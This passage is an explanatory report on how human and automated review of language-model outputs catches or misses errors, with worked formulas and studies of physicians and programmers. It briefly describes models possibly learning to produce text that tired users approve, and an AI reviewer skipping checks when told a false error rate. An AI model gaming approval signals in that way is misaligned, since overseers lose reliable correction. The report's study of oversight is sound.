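# Human Review of Language Model Outputs Without Real-Time Supervision: How the Controls Work and What They Catch

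## What human-in-the-loop oversight means when nobody watches the model work

Human in the loop means that a person must approve or correct a machine's output before it takes effect. Organisations now apply this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a doctor signs off a drafted reply to a patient, or a caseworker approves a machine-written summary. In most of these settings, nobody watches the model while it works, and the reviewer receives the finished text and decides whether to approve it.

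Human review protects a patient or client when the reviewer stops wrong outputs. Laws and company policies often treat the reviewer's presence as the safeguard, but a reviewer can be present and still let errors through. A log full of approvals doesn't show how many wrong outputs the reviewer stopped.

### From patient message to sent reply

Patients increasingly write to their clinicians through online portals, and some hospitals' record software now drafts the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied such a system at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. Each reply went through six stages, and a person or a rule could intervene at any of them.

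1. Before launch, doctors and technical staff wrote the prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every message. They tried each version on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians then tested the final version for three months, and the hospital froze it. People at this stage could shape every later reply at once.
2. A patient's message arrived, and one model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) sorted it into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A rule could send certain messages, say any that mention chest pain, straight to a nurse with no draft at all.
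3. The software combined the prompt for that category with the message and with selected chart data, such as age, allergies and current medicines. A rule could halt the process if a necessary record was missing.
4. A second model, GPT-4, wrote the draft. An automatic check could compare it with the chart before anyone read it.
5. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send the draft straight off. Only here did the process require a person to act on the individual reply.
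6. The reply went to the patient. The hospital could still read a sample of sent replies, correct mistakes and change the prompts.

One published exchange shows what a good reviewer adds at the fifth stage. A patient who had recently had norovirus needed to send in a stool sample. In the draft, the advice was to wait until three weeks had passed. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, so they changed the wait to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

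The clinician reviewing the draft worked from the message, the draft and medical knowledge, without access to the prompts. If the software had put the message in the wrong category, the draft might not have shown it. The records given to the model also vary between hospitals. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the prompt also included the patient's most recent clinical note, according to *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*. A doctor cannot reliably tell from a fluent draft which records the model received.

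Asking the model for its reasons would not reliably show a reviewer how it reached its answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that a language model's explanation comes from the same process as its answer, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the explanation reflects the real basis of the answer or is only plausible. The Groningen clinicians were fully in the loop, since no reply went out without them, but they had not seen how the model produced its output.

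### Modes of oversight

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies oversight arrangements by the person's causal role. With a person in the loop, nothing takes effect until that person acts. With a person *on* the loop, the system runs by default, but the person can stop or change it. Software that waits for approval has a person in the loop, while software that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within thirty seconds has a person on the loop, even if the two screens look almost the same.

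Real-time supervision means that a person watches the system while it works and can stop it at once, as an operator does with a fleet of warehouse robots. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to a radiologist who corrects a machine-written report, because the correction comes before any harm, but that radiologist may not have watched the system work. Checking a finished text before release is human-in-the-loop review, which differs from real-time supervision in what the person can see. Real-time supervision is also hard to arrange. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, act at a speed and scale that people cannot follow.

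In review by exception, a person reads only the outputs that a rule or an alarm flags, and the rest take effect unread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this approach depends on a signal that distinguishes bad outputs from merely unusual ones. It recommends combining modes of review according to the stakes, with approval of individual outputs reserved for cases that exceed a set value or involve vulnerable people.

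In after-the-fact review, people check outputs that are already in use. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read the logs of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Their corrections can improve later answers, but they come after the student has read the incorrect one.

A system can fit any of these labels without anyone exercising judgment. A person who must click "approve" on every decision is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, even if they approve without judging and so provide no oversight. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, calls this ceremonial review. The opposite is substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning.

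### Three procedural controls

A procedural control is a fixed rule that an output must satisfy before it is accepted, no matter who reviews it. Such rules can make up for some of what the reviewer did not see.

An evidence requirement means that claims must come with sources or records that a reader can check. It is meant to catch unsupported claims. For example, a draft that calls a patient's last blood test normal has to point to the result. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) goes further and calls for the system to label every claim with its evidential status, so that the reader can tell a guess from a documented fact.

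A coherence check tests whether an output agrees with itself, with repeated outputs or with other models' outputs. It is meant to catch contradictions, such as a draft with "stop the tablets" in one line and "continue as before" in another, and unstable answers, such as different doses on two runs. It will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

Boundary disclosure is a statement of what information the system lacks, what it cannot do, what it did not do or what it was not tested for. It guards against use beyond the system's competence. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) excluded messages that depended on attached images or documents, because the models could not read them. Such messages do arrive in daily use, and a note above the draft that the model had not processed an attached photograph would give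 the clinician a reason to open the photograph.

### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard description of it, the use of AI as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". A reviewer with this bias may have everything needed to find an error but not look for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

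Besides bias, errors can also get through when a reviewer lacks information, time, competence or the authority to refuse. Organisations can supply some of these while withholding others.

When they consider information, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the telling detail is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. A better interface helps the reviewer notice a detail only if the system recorded it.

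Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in a machine-written analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out, which is the labour the model was supposed to save. The Groningen figures fit this argument fairly well. When clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, they spent a median of 74 seconds writing, against 88 for a blank reply. But they also spent 53 seconds reading before they began, against 34, and total time was about equal (153 and 157 seconds). The argument is too strong for claims that a reviewer can look up, since comparing a stated dose with a medication list takes much less effort than composing the reply. It holds better for summaries and assessments. If reviewers do not get enough time, poor draft text can reach the patient unedited, which *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) labels irresponsibility.

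Professional qualifications do not guarantee that a reviewer is competent. Cao and colleagues asked six radiation oncology clinicians, who had access to the patients' records, to rate drafts for 51 real patient messages. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement on correctness was 0.25, lower than on empathy (0.61) or completeness (0.58). If qualified reviewers differ this much on whether a draft is correct, which drafts get stopped will depend partly on who reviews them.

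A reviewer's authority to override a system can exist only on paper. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff did have the power to reject a notice, but management rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review. An influential list of conditions that an overseer must meet, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, covers this second case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives the conditions as causal power, epistemic access (an understanding of the system and its outputs), self-control and "fitting intentions", which include the will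 to do the job properly.

### What counts as reliable

Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight may count as successful if the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the human alone.

Whether a clinician and a model do better together can depend on whether they are compared with the clinician alone or the model alone. Suppose that in 1,000 replies the model alone would make 50 errors, the clinician alone 80, and the two together 60. The clinician does better with the model, but the model would have done better without the clinician. If a worse model makes 300 errors alone and 150 with the same clinician, review halves the model's errors, but patients would have been safer with the clinician alone, who makes only 80. Something like both cases occurred in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, where physicians reduced the accuracy of a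 good system and a bad system later reduced the physicians' accuracy.

A human-AI pair that meets both criteria performs at least as well as the better of the two would alone, which is a hard standard to meet. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

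Both criteria are comparisons, so a pair can meet them and still let through too many errors. Reliability therefore has a third condition, which is that the number of residual errors, the wrong outputs that remain after all checks, is known and acceptable. Somebody has to measure that number, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions track an error detection rate and test their operators with simulated anomalies. Whether the number is acceptable depends on how severe the errors are. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated test in oncology in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Sixty errors of that kind in 1,000 replies would be a reason to switch the system off, even though sixty clumsy sentences would only be a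 nuisance.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

All three criteria take the reviewer's ability as given, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They claim that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, so someone has to assess an agent while it runs. But a running agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read, and it keeps stopping to request permission. Users develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. With long use, they also lose practice at the underlying task, and with it the skill to notice when something is wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failure as it does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers treat users' approvals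 as a sign of success when training models, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, later models will learn to produce text that is easy to approve.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research document automation bias and fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes partly from developers' own accounts and from a brain-activity study of people writing essays, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence. They present the training loop as a possibility. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent is expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

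Mitchell and colleagues start from the view that reviewing outputs is not enough, which means somebody must supervise the run. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approving each action in a long task impossible by construction. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues propose redesigning the reviewer's job. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, employers would plant known errors to test attention, and staff would regularly do the task without AI.

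The opposing view is that review keeps human judgement in use. Baum and Laux observe that having a necessary role in the process brings engagement and familiarity. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians reach their own assessment first may help preserve diagnostic skill, though they did not test this. Early users of drafted replies did not approve them automatically. In Groningen, about three quarters of replies either started from blank or, by the study's measure, kept less than a tenth of the draft. In one live test that Hu and colleagues summarise, clinicians used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

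Those drafts were often not very good, though, and drafts have since improved. In Cao and colleagues' study, clinicians saw nothing to edit in about 70% of drafts from two newer set-ups, compared with about 28% from Epic, the commercial record system that Groningen also used. Reviewers who seldom find anything to change get little practice at spotting problems. The trend therefore supports Mitchell and colleagues' view on this point, unless reviewers have to form a judgement before reading the draft.

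*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles for the human alongside correcting mistakes. Human review can provide accountability even when it catches no errors, because a patient who receives bad advice can go back to a named doctor. That accountability is worth less if the doctor had no real chance to catch errors, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. One draft reproduced in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* already ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to regulate the human-in-the-loop system as a whole rather than simply put a human in it.

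## How to calculate the errors that get past review

The number of residual errors in a batch depends on four quantities: the number of outputs (N), the share of them that are wrong (p), the share that a person reviews (coverage, c) and the share of wrong outputs under review that the person identifies (detection rate, d). The model produces N × p wrong outputs. If the organisation picks outputs for review at random, the reviewer sees a share c of the wrong ones and catches a share d of those. The rest get through:

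residual errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 5% are wrong. A reviewer who reads them all and detects 30% of the errors catches 15 of the 50 wrong drafts and misses 35. A model with a 3.5% error rate and no reviewer would leave the same number. The share of errors caught equals the share of drafts read times the share of errors detected in those drafts, so a low value of either limits the result. If only half of the drafts were read, the same reviewer would leave 42.5 errors on average and a perfect reviewer would leave 25.

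The formula assumes that the reviewer fixes every error they find. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop that assumption in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker who spots a bad output redoes the task and may fail at it. If the reviewer in the example properly fixed only 12 of the 15 errors, 38 would remain.

### False rejections

Reviewers can also reject correct drafts. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 correct drafts, that adds 47.5 false rejections to the 15 justified ones, so only about a quarter of the 62.5 rejections are justified. This proportion falls as the model improves. If 1% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer rejected wrong and correct drafts at the same rates as before, there would be 3 justified rejections and 49.5 false ones.

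Some false rejections only waste time, but others lead to changes that add a mistake to a correct draft. With 5% of drafts wrong, review would add more errors than it removed if more than 15 of the 47.5 needlessly rejected drafts (about one in three) ended up wrong. With 1% of drafts wrong, the same would happen if one in sixteen did.

A count of rejections can therefore mislead a manager. In the example the reviewer rejects 6.25% of drafts, and a manager who knew that about 5% were wrong might conclude that the reviewer was finding nearly all of them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a correction for automated judges that works equally well for people. If f is the false rejection rate, then

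rejection rate = f + (d − f) × p

An organisation that knows d and f can solve this for p. To estimate them, it needs a smaller set of outputs whose correctness it already knows. If d and f are equal, the rejection rate contains no information about p, because the reviewer rejects good and bad outputs equally often.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the organisation adds an automated check that catches half of the errors. If its misses are independent of the person's, it catches half of the 35 errors that the person let through, and 17.5 remain. If it catches everything that the person catches and ten errors more, 25 remain, and the person's review makes no difference to the count. If the two never catch the same error, 10 remain. The number of remaining errors is N × p × (1 − d₁ − d₂ + b), where d₁ and d₂ are the two detection rates and b is the share of errors that both checks catch.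 An organisation that knows only the detection rates can't tell which of these cases it is in.

Two checks can miss the same errors even if they have no contact with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working independently made correlated mistakes. In a model by Eckhardt and Lee, such shared mistakes come from inputs that are hard for everyone.

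Shared blind spots can affect the number of remaining errors more than the number of checks does. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are easy to find and 25 are hard. The person catches 14 easy errors and 1 hard one, and the automated check catches 22 easy errors and 3 hard ones, so their overall detection rates are still 30% and 50%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 22 errors remain, 21 of them hard. Adding a third check with the same detection rates in each group as the automated one would leave about 19 errors, although a calculation that assumed all misses were independent would predict fewer than 9. A third check that caught half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones would leave about 12, even though it would detect only 25% of errors overall.

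Language models share many of their blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, those judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

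independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The sample deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable, and the overlap on plain factual mistakes may differ. But better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

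*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes one way the overlap arises. A model that reviews code without a specification can only check the code against itself, because it has no record of what the programmer wanted. Checks that use different information can do much better. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents' clinical actions. A set of fixed rules detected 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%, close to the 96% expected if their errors were independent. The same study shows that a check with a high overall detection rate can still miss one kind of fault completely. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a necessary laboratory check.

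Pairing the original model with one from another developer can catch more errors than running the original model twice, but fewer than two independent reviewers would. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. A fresh session of the model that wrote the pieces and a strong model from another company together found 85 of the errors, including 35 that both found. Independent reviewers with the same individual totals would have found about 96. Two fresh sessions of the original model found only 64. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer.

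*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that the independence of a human reviewer from an automated check has to be measured for each pairing, and that the way an organisation arranges review can easily destroy it. One possible cause is social loafing, in which people make less effort because someone else has checked or will check the work. If the reviewer's detection rate fell from 30% to 20% because the automated check had gone first, 20 errors would remain instead of 17.5. The risk seems to depend on how reliable the partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor one can lead people to work harder.

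### How many clean audits are enough

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing may point to a long run of audited outputs with no errors. If a share q of outputs were wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen outputs would all be correct is (1 − q)^k. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, this chance must be no more than 5%, so k must be at least ln 20 / −ln(1 − q). Since ln 20 is about 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, the organisation needs to audit about 3/q outputs and find no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It requires about 300 error-free outputs to claim an error rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

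*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies the rule to the decision to skip review. In Lijo's experiment, a language model wrote 140 short financial briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. That limit is slightly too low, because the briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings and so were not fully independent. The auditor was a program that compared every figure with the filings, so it was very unlikely to miss a wrong one.

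Human auditors miss some errors. If the true error rate is q, an auditor with detection rate d flags only a share d × q of the outputs. The chance of finding no errors in k audits therefore rises to (1 − d × q)^k, and the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(k × d). After 300 clean audits by someone who detects 30% of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 1,000 clean audits. Veterinary scientists face the same problem when showing that a herd is free of disease, and all the formulas for this in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allow for tests that miss infections.

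The corrected limit depends on an accurate value of d. If the auditor detects only 20% of errors, 300 clean audits put the error rate below 5%. If the auditor never notices a certain type of error, no number of clean audits can put an upper limit on how common it is. An auditor who wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts would flag about 15 out of 300 even if the model had made no errors. If that auditor flags none, this suggests that they have stopped reading closely, in which case their detection rate is probably below 30%.

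### Why reviewers check less as the model improves

The calculations so far use a fixed detection rate, but the rate depends on how long reviewers choose to look. Lijo models a reviewer who tries to minimise total time, including the time somebody later loses to any error that escapes. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. In Lijo's main example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes.

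After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error that the reviewer hasn't found is p × e^(−V/κ). Finding it would save 590 minutes, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly one in five. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. This stopping point is the same whatever the model's error rate was at the start. With a better model, the reviewer simply reaches it sooner, as these figures from Lijo's formulas show:

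| Drafts that are wrong | Minutes of checking per draft | Detection rate | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

When the share of wrong drafts falls from 10% to 1%, the organisation saves a lot of time, but the same number of errors reaches the reader. Accuracy improves only once the error rate is below 0.85% and the reviewer has stopped checking.

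Those figures apply only if the reviewer knows the model's true error rate. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes 1% are, they check each draft for less than a minute, and 85 errors per 1,000 drafts get past review instead of 8.5. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but after accounting for the extra errors, the organisation has a net loss of about 33 minutes per draft. If the reviewer instead believes the model is ten times worse than it is, the organisation loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

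Lijo simulated two million drafts for each setting, and the results matched the formulas. This confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how reviewers behave. Other simulations show that the constant escape rate depends on the assumptions. If the reviewer stops at the first error they find, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the model errs 30% of the time, and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better model. The result about trust depends less on the assumptions. In 12 comparisons with different assumptions about how detection improves with time, over-trust never led to slower checking or fewer escaped errors.

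Lijo also ran an experiment with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked briefs with nine financial figures each and could look up every figure in the company's filings. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer did more lookups as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either everything or nothing. In the main test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when the prompt gave the true rate. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help much, since in 26 of 40 reviews the model called the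 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The sample was small, with 540 sessions and 40 drafts in the main comparison. The only reviewer was one model with the costs written into its prompt, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about people. It does show that an organisation can weaken an automated reviewer just by overstating the quality of the drafts.

Economic models in which checking takes effort mostly predict that people check less as AI improves, but they differ on what happens to the errors. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, assume a worker with fixed hours who wants to maximize the number of successful projects. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time on each project and takes on more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, total successes rise. But their equations also imply that the share of projects that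 fail rises until the worker stops checking. If setting up a project takes as long as correcting an error does on average, the failure rate rises from 32% with a useless AI to 50% at the point where checking stops, even though successes per hour rise by more than half. If the worker overrates the AI badly enough, total successes can fall below what the worker would achieve alone.

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a small difference in skill at checking can separate a worker who verifies carefully from one who accepts everything. A more capable AI can then lower the quality of some people's work, because it leads workers who are bad at checking to hand over tasks they used to do well themselves.

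*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can take more effort to verify than less accurate output, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and even a motivated reviewer has limited capacity. In Lijo's model, this would mean that κ rises as p falls. If κ doubled from 5 to 10 minutes, the reviewer would stop checking with a 1.7% chance of a remaining error instead of 0.85%. Lijo's experiment can't show whether κ rises this way, because it included almost no wrong drafts at low error rates.

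Paying reviewers for accuracy also becomes less effective as errors become rarer. With a bonus for each correct output, checking raises a reviewer's pay only when the model is wrong, so if errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be about ten times larger to produce the same effort. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, a company may therefore have reason to prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

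They propose that the employer plant errors in a known share of the drafts and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. With planted errors in 5% of drafts, the reviewer has about one error to find in every 20 drafts, however good the model becomes. The planted errors have to look like the model's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to look only for the planted ones. Before the drafts go out, the employer also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed, and counting these misses gives a direct estimate of the detection rate.

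## How many planted errors people find in machine-written text

Researchers have used planted errors to measure the detection rate that the calculations above had to assume. In one study of physicians and one of programmers, people reviewing the output of AI systems stopped between a quarter and two fifths of the planted errors.

### How researchers plant errors and count catches

If reviewers read n planted errors between them and catch x, the estimated detection rate d is x/n. Its 95% margin of error is roughly

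1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n)

Estimating a true rate of 30% with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes about 80 readings of planted errors. It takes more if each reviewer reads several errors, because one careless reviewer then misses several.

Omissions are harder to plant than wrong statements, which only require changing a dose or a name. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted omissions in clinical notes of the kind written by AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. They needed complete notes to delete facts from, but all 98 clinician-written notes they audited differed from the transcript in ways that mattered, averaging about 11 differences per note in one collection and 7 in the other. So they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to include them, deleted one fact and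 had a panel of models confirm that it was gone. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as catching an error. The strictest measure is whether the final text is correct. A looser one is whether the reviewer marked the error, even if they failed to fix it. Counting any rejection of the whole draft is looser still, because a reviewer who rejects a draft for its tone can stop the error without noticing it.

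Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because each is the only error in its text. Fox and colleagues have some evidence of this from an automated reviewer. It ranked the flawed text below the correct version about 94% of the time for errors they had constructed and 83% of the time for errors physicians had curated. But the physicians' texts came without a transcript to check them against, which could explain some of the gap.

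Some natural errors cannot be found by reading the note alone, although the clinician who was in the room might remember what happened. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in notes from three commercial scribes, gives examples. In one note, the software supplied a first name for a patient whose name is inaudible in the recording. In another, it changed "yesterday" to a specific calendar date. In a third, a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

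Other features of the method make planted errors harder to find. Researchers often choose subtle mistakes, and reviewers of invented cases lack the knowledge they would have of their own patients. But participants may expect errors and read more carefully than they would at work. A planted-error result is therefore best read as the detection rate for those errors under those conditions.

### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

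Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-error study on drafted replies to patients, like those the Groningen system produces. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

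Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Only five caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one caught and corrected all four. Fox and colleagues, who cite the same experiment, put the catch rate at about a quarter to a third for both factual errors and omissions. This is close to the 30% assumed in the worked examples above.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of review would count those replies as checked. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

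The sample was small, and five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate of about 11% to 47%. The setting was also artificial, and clinicians have treated drafts quite differently in live use. Hu and colleagues summarise one pilot in which staff used 12% of more than 21,000 drafts, and another in which average use was 20%. In those hospitals, most flawed drafts never reached a patient because the clinician did not use them. This protects patients even when nobody detects the error, but the protection will weaken as drafts improve and clinicians use more of them.

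The similar catch rates for factual errors and omissions are surprising, because omissions should be harder to find. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) explain why in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and medicine: a reviewer has to recognise what is absent, whereas a wrong statement is on the page. Fox and colleagues suggest that only automated reviewers may have particular trouble with omissions. Four planted errors are too few to settle this, since the difficulty of a single error could easily outweigh any general difference between factual errors and omissions.

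### Programmers supervising a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what reviewers do before they miss an error. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote a function from a list of requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

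In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

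Results varied widely between the tasks behind that average. In a billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed the error. In a timetable task, the agent merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped, and only 1 of 12 fixed it. The same people could have scored far higher or lower with different defects.

Few participants simply trusted the checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something more, such as reading the code or running another test. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and their counts show where the 43 unresolved defects escaped:

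| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the unresolved defects remained because participants checked only in a general way. In the billing task, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have. To think of the refund test, participants had to ask which requirement the code might have broken. Some asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, which left the choice of what to check to the system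 that had made the mistake.

Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unresolved (79%). Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so confidence ratings would have done little to identify defective work. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect.

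They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the tasks where they failed. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so this does not show that another five minutes would have helped them succeed on the other tasks.

Self-described beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who delegate work to agents every day may be no better at reviewing the results than people who rarely do.

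The rarity of errors cannot explain the misses either, because four of every six tasks contained some kind of defect. Having just seen a failure may have mattered more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

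Showing participants their results may have helped more. After the first three tasks, they learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, their checks more often targeted the right requirement and they were better at recognising a defect when a test exposed it, although they did not check more often. Practice could account for part of this gain. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, and such suspicion would also make the detection rate higher in a study than in ordinary work.

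### Clinicians with the source beside them

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had to rely partly on their own knowledge to see that a draft was wrong. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested an easier task, in which reviewers had the full source next to the summary and knew what kind of error to look for. Three clinicians read a language model's summaries of consultations and hospital stays and highlighted important content that the summaries had left out. The model had made these omissions itself rather than researchers planting them.

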